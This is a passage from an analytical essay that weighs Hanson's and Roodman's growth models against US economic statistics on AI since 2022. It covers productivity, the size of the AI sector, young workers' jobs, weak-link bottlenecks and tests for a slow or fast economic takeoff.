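Hanson also tested both formulas on data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put industry's crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, barely changed. He concluded that the model was better at estimating growth rates than dates.

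Growth since 2000 is evidence against that conclusion. With the May parameters, world output should have grown about 5.2% a year between 2000 and 2019, reaching 2.7 times its initial size. By Roodman's figures it only doubled, growing about 3.6% a year. The world economy has never approached the 11% a year that a 6.3-year doubling time requires. Hanson explains in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the transition is not over and that growth is still rising slowly towards that rate. But the forecast of a two-week doubling time then depends on a rate of industrial growth that nobody has observed. If industry's final doubling time is instead 19 years, as observed from 2000 to 2019, industry grows only 48 times as fast as farming did, and the same method gives the next regime a doubling time of about five months.

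Hanson also looked for activities that were already growing at industry's eventual pace before the rest of the economy caught up. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He cautiously suggested that the new regime might really be a new way of developing and spreading knowledge through networks of specialists. If so, an observer in 1750 who knew to count journals could have found the new regime long before it affected total output.

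### How much weight the early data can bear

Roodman points out problems with both of Hanson's additions to the prehistoric data. The genetic evidence for 2 million BC concerns the breeding population from which modern people descend, which may have been much smaller than the number of people alive. Kenneth Weiss's figure of half a million people for 750,000 BC seems to contain an arithmetical error. He multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives about 9.7 million. That is more than twice the roughly 4 million in Roodman's series for 10,000 BC, and would leave no growth to explain between the two dates.

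These errors have little effect on the forecast. Growth from 10,000 people in 2 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC means the population doubled every 230,000 years on average. The older guesses that Hanson rejected start with 125,000 people in 1 million BC and imply a doubling every 198,000 years. The longest of his three forecasts, 2.3 weeks, comes from comparing industry with farming, so it does not use the foraging figures.

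Doubts about the farming era are more serious. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviews six sets of historical population figures and calls the method behind all of them "educated guess-work". Published estimates for the same date seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because, as Roodman explains, authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

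In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much the case against Hanson's model can depend on the estimate of world population in AD 1. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up during the farming era, contrary to Hanson's model. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same extrapolation gives a plausible 100-fold increase, and the evidence of acceleration disappears. Christiano accepted that the estimate could be that far wrong.

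### Two transitions, at different dates in different countries

Even perfect data would contain only two economic transitions. Hanson treats them as samples from a fixed distribution, but two samples give very little information about a distribution, and the third sample, from animal brains, comes from a different process. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the forecast a reasonable best guess if the regimes follow a regular pattern, but says there is no strong reason to expect one.

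Another difficulty is that world totals combine countries that industrialised at different times. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke estimate dates ranging from 1812 for Britain to 1977 for China. Even if every country had switched abruptly at its own date, world output would have accelerated gradually, and fitting Hanson's formula to it would have given a low value of a. Some of what looks like complementarity between farming and industry may therefore be the time industry took to spread between countries.

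The spread of industry between countries cannot explain all of the low value, because growth also accelerated gradually within Britain. But to the extent that spread does explain it, a technology that reached most countries at about the same time would bring a sharper world transition than industry did, and the three-year figure in the table would be too long.

Farming also spread unevenly, over several thousand years, but Hanson's value of a for farming is high because farming grew so slowly. In the model, the 165 years between the British and Chinese onsets equal 26 industrial doubling times, but less than a fifth of a farming doubling time.

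### Separate regimes or continuous acceleration

The main alternative to Hanson's account is a single, continuously accelerating curve. Hanson tested a simple version, which had an average error of 10% and predicted infinite output in 2004. At about the same time, Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted a more flexible version and put the critical date at 2052, give or take ten years.

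Roodman's model is the most careful attempt of this kind. The paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but it dates from June 2020, and its data end in 2019. Its central equation is

growth rate = s × (output)^B + d + random shocks

where s reflects how much output people reinvest and d is a small rate of decay. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

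Extended forward, the model produces infinite output in a median year of 2047. With other choices of data, the median falls between 2041 and 2060. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

The random shocks are the main advance over earlier versions, because each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. According to Garfinkel, about a quarter of simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC take off before AD 1. Continuous acceleration could therefore have produced an industrial revolution around 1800, but was far from certain to do so.

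Christiano prefers a single accelerating curve to three exponential curves, partly because it needs fewer parameters. A model with more parameters should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argues that three exponentials fit badly after 1500, the period with the best data.

Roodman also objects that Hanson's model has no theory behind it. Each term grows over time regardless of the state of the economy, so, read literally, the model implies that the beginnings of industry already existed among our ancestors 2 million years ago. Hanson suggests that a new regime may be possible only once the old one reaches a certain scale, so that farming required enough foragers and industry required enough farmers. This is reasonable, but it is not part of the equations he fitted.

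Garfinkel leans towards separate regimes, mainly because of evidence missing from world totals. Nomadic foragers could not accumulate much capital. Farmers increased output by clearing land and improving crops, while industrial economies draw on fossil fuels and organised research. The Industrial Revolution also began in Britain when China had about 30 times as many people, even though the usual theory of continuous acceleration holds that more people produce more ideas. Christiano replies that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something caused them all to change together.

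Garfinkel's statistical test cannot distinguish between the two accounts because the old data are too poor. Using population figures up to 1700, he estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady growth but also extends almost to Roodman's 0.55.

Recent data are better, and they fit neither account well. Roodman's model underestimates output in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and overestimates growth since 1960. He now thinks it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that the last episode is over. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

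A third possibility is that growth has breaks but is not exponential between them. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after 50 years, compared with 269 if it grows 2% a year. In the distant past, the yearly gain occasionally changed in size. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern across countries and periods. These results are about productivity rather than total output, so they do not directly refute Hanson's model, but they make it doubtful that a regime has a natural constant growth rate to project into the future.

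The choice between Hanson's and Roodman's models makes a great difference to how much warning output figures could give. Without decay or shocks, Roodman's equation implies that

time to go from growth rate g to a higher rate h = (1/g − 1/h) / B

If world growth rose one percentage point above its 2000–2019 average, it would take about 32 more years to reach 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. In Hanson's model, with a new regime in which the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks, the same increase would take about two years if the transition were as gradual as the one to industry, or about four weeks if it were as sharp as the one to farming. In the four-week case, growth could become explosive between one quarterly GDP report and the next.

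## What economic statistics show of AI's growth since 2022

If AI is starting a new growth regime, November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, is a convenient start date. Economists can follow this change through quarterly output figures, monthly payrolls and company accounts, whereas historians had to reconstruct the output of industrialising Britain long afterwards. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States. By mid-2026, it showed that the AI sector was more than doubling every year while the economy as a whole grew at about its usual rate.

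### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final journal version 2021) proposed several tests of whether that point was near.

The main tests come from a model in which

output = F(A × K, L)

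K is information capital, such as computers and software, A is its productivity, and L is labour, which here stands for all other inputs. Whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase capital relative to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more of the cheaper capital that its share of income rises. The economy then relies increasingly on an input that it can produce itself, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share shrinks, and the slow growth of labour limits economic growth however good computers become.

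Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and information capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth took about 70 years to explode. Wages also rose faster and faster, although workers' share of income fell towards zero.

| Test | Result in US data up to about 2015 | Does Stanford's tracker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous (close to 1) | No, too hard to estimate regularly |
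| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Yes |
| Rising share of income for capital | Positive | Yes |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | No, a takeoff could push it either way |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | Yes |
| Rising productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | No, too little regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's actual share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace would reach 80% around 2100. This date deserves little weight because Nordhaus used a linear trend to forecast a process whose main feature is acceleration.

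### The Transformation Tracker

Researchers at Stanford University use three of these tests in the Transformation Tracker, a monthly scoreboard of 12 US indicators. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the scoreboard, which also includes interest rates, energy use and the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital throughout the supply chain. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines could make more machines without paid human work.

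The lab classifies each indicator by comparing it with simulated histories:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and estimates how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
2. It generates many artificial histories from this model and refits the model to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the trend.
3. It continues each history beyond 2019 as if the trend had stopped in 2010, with random deviations around the 2010 level.
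4. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. A reading at or below the 20th counts as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
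| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, both in electronics and in the highest-scoring industry |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It had counted seven neutral, three mild and two strong indicators in May, and the balance had since shifted by one indicator.

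Some of these signals could be due to chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would still have a 20% chance of reaching at least the mild level and a 5% chance of reaching the strong one. On average, 2.4 indicators would reach at least the mild level and 0.6 would reach the strong one, compared with the six and two that the lab found. But the six are not independent, since several describe the same stock of business assets.

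Under the third step, old trends also count as new evidence. Both strong indicators were rising long before ChatGPT, and those trends have continued. They are good evidence of a long shift towards capital and software, but weak evidence that AI has changed the pace of that shift. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautioned in an earlier version of its tracker that the indicators are consistent with a takeoff but do not prove that one is coming.

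### A productivity boom or a fall in hours

Nordhaus's most direct test, rising productivity growth, is now much disputed. US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year after 2022. Total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment, grew much less.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a regime-switching model to interpret these figures. The model assumes that average productivity growth occasionally switches between a high and a low level, with quarterly fluctuations around each. Using data through the end of 2025, the paper estimates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime at about 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP.

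"Regime" here means something much smaller than a growth regime like farming or industry. The model's last clear high regime included the late 1990s, when US productivity growth reached 2.5% a year, according to economist Diane Coyle's Arab News column *A world of abundance?* (2025).

The economists also checked how the 1990s boom would have looked at the time. The model normally uses the whole series, so its estimate for 1995 draws on later data. When they gave it only data up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, but neither showed with certainty that a boom had begun. Labour productivity gave the stronger signal, as it does now. The test still understates the confusion at the time, because it uses figures that statisticians have since revised.

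The rerun is good evidence that an uncertain reading today does not rule out a boom in progress. It does not make a boom more likely than the 57% and 21% already imply, because a temporary rise in productivity would look equally uncertain at first.

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Philip Luck argues that the rise in productivity growth is temporary. Productivity growth is output growth minus growth in hours worked. Annual growth in hours was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed, so the slowdown in hours can account for the whole pickup. In 1995–2000, by contrast, annual output growth rose from about 3% to 5%.

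Luck attributes the change in hours to firms that had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later cut back. Hours growth did slow most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the AI model Claude, predicted which industries would cut back or where productivity would accelerate. This is useful evidence about the early part of the pickup, but the industry productivity data end in 2024, so a later effect is still possible.

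Carollo, Crane and colleagues also conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Imas interprets the same aggregate figures more optimistically and takes a large upward revision in March 2026 as a sign that AI gains had begun to appear (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, 2026).

### The productivity J-curve

Low TFP growth could also be an early stage of a boom. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. They argue that firms must invest in new procedures, training and organisation before a major technology pays off, and that official statistics miss much of this investment.

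Suppose 100 people produce goods worth $10 million a year, and their employer moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI. Sales fall to $9 million with the same hours, so measured productivity falls 10%. If the redesign is an asset worth $1 million, the firm has produced as much as before, but the statistics omit that asset. When the ten people return and the new methods raise sales to $12 million, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

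Gains from electric motors in American factories were similarly delayed, and *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) notes that measured gains from such technologies have historically come years after the investment. But the J-curve alone is not enough to distinguish a coming boom from a failed investment, because productivity dips in both cases. The case for a boom also needs evidence that firms are reorganising and that those that reorganised earlier are now producing more.

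Luck finds that growth in both capital and hours worked slowed. The slowdown in capital is hard to reconcile with an AI investment boom unless the statistics badly undercount intangible capital, and the J-curve predicts that kind of undercount. Capital per hour can also rise while capital growth slows, as long as capital still grows faster than hours. The San Francisco Fed's economists could therefore be right that workers have better tools, even if most of the change in capital per hour came from hours.

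### How fast the AI sector is growing

The national totals give little idea of how fast the AI sector is growing. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimated the sector's size in the United States from data centres' electricity use. They worked out how many hours of computing the electricity could power on each type of chip, then multiplied the hours by rental prices. The last column of the table below converts the growth in 2025 into a doubling time.

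| US AI sector | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion | 9 months |
| Computing capacity, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million | 7 months |
| Revenue from AI services | $28 billion | $68 billion | $164 billion | 9 months |
| Quality-adjusted output (2023 = 1) | 1 | 24 | 567 | under 3 months |

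Korinek and McKelvey estimated the revenue figures rather than taking them from company accounts. They assumed that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, and that half of all computing goes to serving users and half to developing models.

The quality adjustment is the most striking and most debatable part of the estimate. AI companies charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. The lowest price per token at a given level of test performance fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But the number of tokens models used per answer grew about 2.2-fold a year, so the cost of an answer of a given quality fell about 16-fold a year. For model development, Korinek and McKelvey counted a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they name such algorithmic progress as the largest of three causes of growth,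 ahead of more data centres and better chips.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that an answer costing a sixteenth as much is not necessarily sixteen times as useful. Much of the price fall is also for performance that older models had already reached, which matters little to a buyer who needs the newest. The 24-fold growth is therefore better evidence of what the sector could supply than of the value people get from it. The growth in spending and computing capacity is better supported, and a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales gives even faster growth.

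The AI sector is still small in current dollars. Korinek and McKelvey define "AI GDP" as AI services plus investment in new models, minus electricity and labour. It was about $251 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP. It grew by $148 billion that year, which is about half a percentage point of GDP. Another year at the same growth rate would add about 1.2 points, enough to meet the one-point standard for detection used earlier in the simple two-sector model.

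The AI sector is hard to see in national accounts for several reasons. Businesses buy many AI services as inputs, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. Falling prices also make revenue grow far more slowly than quantity, as in the two-sector model with price changes. Many people also use AI for free. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that US consumers get a surplus of $172 billion a year from generative AI, meaning value beyond what they pay.

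Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvements would add two percentage points to US growth in 2024 and four in 2025 if they passed fully into final output. They present these figures as upper limits and do not claim that errors in the statistics are large today. Earlier economists looked for unmeasured growth from the internet and found too little to explain the slowdown in productivity.

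Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, compare measuring AI to measuring the factory system. Tables of what British industries bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and cotton, but an observer would also have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see the new way of working. For AI, they propose tracking what firms use it for and how people spend their working time.

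People in the AI industry often feel that the official figures must be missing something. The AI research newsletter Import AI wrote in 2026 that those who work in AI find its abilities impossible to reconcile with a normal economy. Their view is worth taking seriously because they know the technology, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where bottlenecks can prevent much of the gain.

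### More code, fewer finished products

Software is the best place to look for such bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes a third of the work behind a release, and AI lets programmers do that part 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls from 1 to

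2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 = 0.79

and the same people can finish about 27% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could finish only 50% more until something also sped up design, testing and approval.

Many firms are also at an early stage of adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41% of individuals surveyed used generative AI for work. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of executives that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived.

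### Young workers' jobs

The clearest sign of a possible effect on employment is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records from the company ADP up to June 2026, found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

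Such a gap hardly affects total national employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in a similar ADP sample, so even if all of them had jobs exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall would equal only 1.4% of employment.

Economists agree more about the slowdown than about its cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises the conflicting studies:

- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in US firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not.
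- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes within firms had no relationship to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler could explain the decline in junior hiring by exposure to remote work.
- Johnston and Makridis found higher employment in US sectors more exposed to AI, in data up to 2024.

The Danish result seriously challenges an AI explanation, because firms that embrace AI should be the first to need fewer juniors. But AI could have a weaker effect in Denmark, and encouraging staff to use AI is a rough measure of how much work a firm hands over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap persists after they account for remote work and interest rates. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they do not present it as a causal estimate.

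### Which indicators should move first

Soto and colleagues expect a major technology to affect the economy in three stages. First it becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and employment change. Within the last stage, productivity should rise first in the industries most exposed to AI. The table splits that stage accordingly.

| Expected order | What to watch | Reading in mid-2026 |
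|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's abilities and the cost of computing | The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every several months, and chips cost much less for the same computing power |
| 2 | Data-centre investment and business adoption | Both are rising, but most firms use AI little |
| 3 | Hiring in exposed occupations | Weak for young workers, for disputed reasons |
| 4 | Productivity in industries with high exposure compared with the rest | Higher, but with no clear widening of the gap |
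| 5 | National TFP and output growth | No break from recent levels |

Industrial Britain followed a similar order, with cotton and coal growing rapidly long before total output did. By mid-2026, the United States had clearly reached the second stage, but whether it had reached the third is uncertain. The fourth would be the most informative to watch next, because cutting surplus workers could raise national productivity without AI but would not raise it specifically in the industries that use AI most.

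Some indicators can move out of order. Interest rates may rise early if people save less because they expect to be much richer, though rates also rise for unrelated reasons. Carollo and colleagues report that higher prices for software and data-centre components such as memory chips had already raised headline inflation. This is a sign of heavy investment, but it does not show that the investment will pay off.

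The last stage could also arrive abruptly. At present, competition between AI models drives down the price of their work almost as fast as the quantity grows. Korinek and McKelvey argue that if AI became a close substitute for human labour, the price of its work would start to depend on the wages of the workers it replaced and might stop falling so fast. Growth in computing capacity, which had barely affected GDP, would then raise it directly.

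## How long human labour and AI might share production

Forecasts of how long people and AI will share production run from a few years to most of a century, a range about as wide as the one Hanson's extrapolation gives. AI made up less than 1% of US GDP in 2025, so the overlap has hardly begun when measured by output. Forecasters at both ends of the range expect AI to keep improving, but they disagree about how soon firms will hand work over to it and how much the work that still needs people will limit the rest of production.

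### The case for decades

In *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), an essay for Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford compares AI with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Engineers took about a century to put engines into ships and locomotives, and farmers still ploughed with horses a century after that. Railways increased the demand for horses at first, because goods still had to get from the station to the door. Crawford notes that each great transition was faster than the one before and guesses that the AI transition will take decades.

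Part of the essay is out of date. Crawford wrote that AI had little ability to plan or check facts, but the length of the software tasks it can complete has been doubling every several months.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates an earlier essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities grow rapidly. They divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption by individuals, and changes to organisations and laws. In his slides, Narayanan argues that every stage has a speed limit. Self-driving cars took decades, for example, because developers had to learn from how the cars performed on real roads.

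Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is that many people have access to AI but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. The second example also supports the opposite view, because use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. A product change removed a delay that had looked like a matter of human habit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, objects to the comparisons they chose and adds that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

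Laws may keep people in some jobs however good AI becomes. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) separates doing a job from judging the result, and assumes that licensing or liability reserves a fixed share of the judging for people. Suppose an occupation is 80% execution and 20% evaluation, and the law reserves half of the evaluation. AI can then take over at most 90% of the work. If lower prices raised demand tenfold, the occupation would employ as many people as before. The fixed share is an assumption, however, and legislators could reduce it.

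### Weak links

An economy can also keep needing people because its tasks depend on one another. A house must be both designed and built, and extra designs do not replace the building work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarcest tasks "weak links". How much they matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential.

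With two equally important tasks and σ at 0.5,

output = 2 / (1/design + 1/building)

Suppose AI takes over design and produces ever more of it, while people build as much as before.

| Design | Building | Total output | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 | 0% |

In this two-task example, output only doubles even if AI provides unlimited free design. If half the workforce had been designers and all of them became builders, output could quadruple at most. The builders' share of income rises from 50% towards 100%, so human labour remains a large part of the economy by value long after AI has taken over design.

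Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the effect of making some tasks unlimited while the output of all the others stays fixed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand. They apply it to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they put at half of all pay, or a third of GDP.

| Work that AI makes unlimited | Gain in GDP if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.75 |
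|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The result for cognitive work depends so heavily on σ that the formula alone cannot settle the dispute. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite a separate estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, but nobody has observed how easily an economy could adjust to nearly free cognitive work. The formula also leaves out workers who change jobs, and this omission matters more the longer the adjustment lasts.

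In their full model, machines take over more tasks each year, including research tasks. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks, as in American private business since 1950. Incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

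Even the fast version therefore has people and machines sharing production for about 40 years. But that version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate, so it already fits badly. The slow version relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The model explains well why automation can disappoint, but it is a weak basis for predicting when changes will happen.

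*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than in any of their scenarios. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the wider disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak links.

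The last tasks may also take the longest to automate. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model AI that learns each task from data generated by economic activity. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks people perform eventually falls as a power of time rather than by a constant percentage each year. For example, a share proportional to 1/time that reaches 50% after 10 years would reach 25% after 20 years, 12.5% after 40 and 6.25% after 80. People keep the remaining tasks, even those AI could do, because computing power earns more elsewhere. If the economy can build more capital, growth in the model explodes despite the weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

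### What replacement within years would require

The fast forecasts rest on the feedback loop between population and ideas that Michael Kremer used to explain past growth. Tom Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that this loop stopped around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace people in production and research would restore it, because an economy could spend its extra output on more AI workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds a tenfold acceleration plausible on these grounds, but warns against high confidence because regulation, limited energy or slow automation could prevent it.

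Automated production matters more to this argument than automated research. Trammell and Korinek review the models and find that growth rises dramatically if machines can make more machines without human help. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

Research could still come first, because AI developers are already automating parts of their own work. Each improvement in AI gives them more or better automated researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI becomes twice as efficient, which doubles the amount of research it can do. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows down.

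*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing, from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both can feed the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but if AI cannot do some essential task, people still limit the pace of research too. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, the gain in any field of research likewise depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how well it performs them and how tight the bottlenecks are.

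Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research together with the rest of the economy. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The six years are counted from the full automation of software research, not from today.

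The simulation may also be too fast, because models of this kind usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls that implausible for the enormous numbers of researchers that automation would bring, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

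AI needs robots and factories to do physical work itself. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which would raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. That estimate multiplies a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling from more people in manual jobs. Demand for manual workers would therefore rise before it fell, much as machine-spun yarn created work for handloom weavers.

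Robot factories would then replace the workers and copy themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year, using US data on what each industry buys from the others. In the simple two-sector model, a sector that doubles yearly goes from 10% to 90% of output in 6.6 years.

The number of robots is not yet growing at anything close to that pace. It most recently took six years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that annual production doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until manufacturers open new factories. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Humanoid production would reach that limit in about 15 years if it doubled every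 three years, or in about five if it doubled every year.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually for years but hardly affect output until it was almost able to transform the economy. Even slow technical change would then fail the test.

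Christiano replied with a simple calculation. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI output plus human output, and that AI output triples every year. The table holds human output at 1.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
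| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. In the four years before that, it rises by 98%, and a little growth in human output takes it past a doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year and human output grew 3%, total output would rise by only about 67% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. With the same human growth, the takeoff counts as slow if AI output grows less than about 3.2-fold each year and fast if it grows more.

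Recent growth is close to that boundary. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that revenue from AI services in the United States grew 2.4-fold in 2025 and computing capacity grew 3.1-fold. Neither figure measures AI that can replace people outright, because most customers combine AI with their own work.

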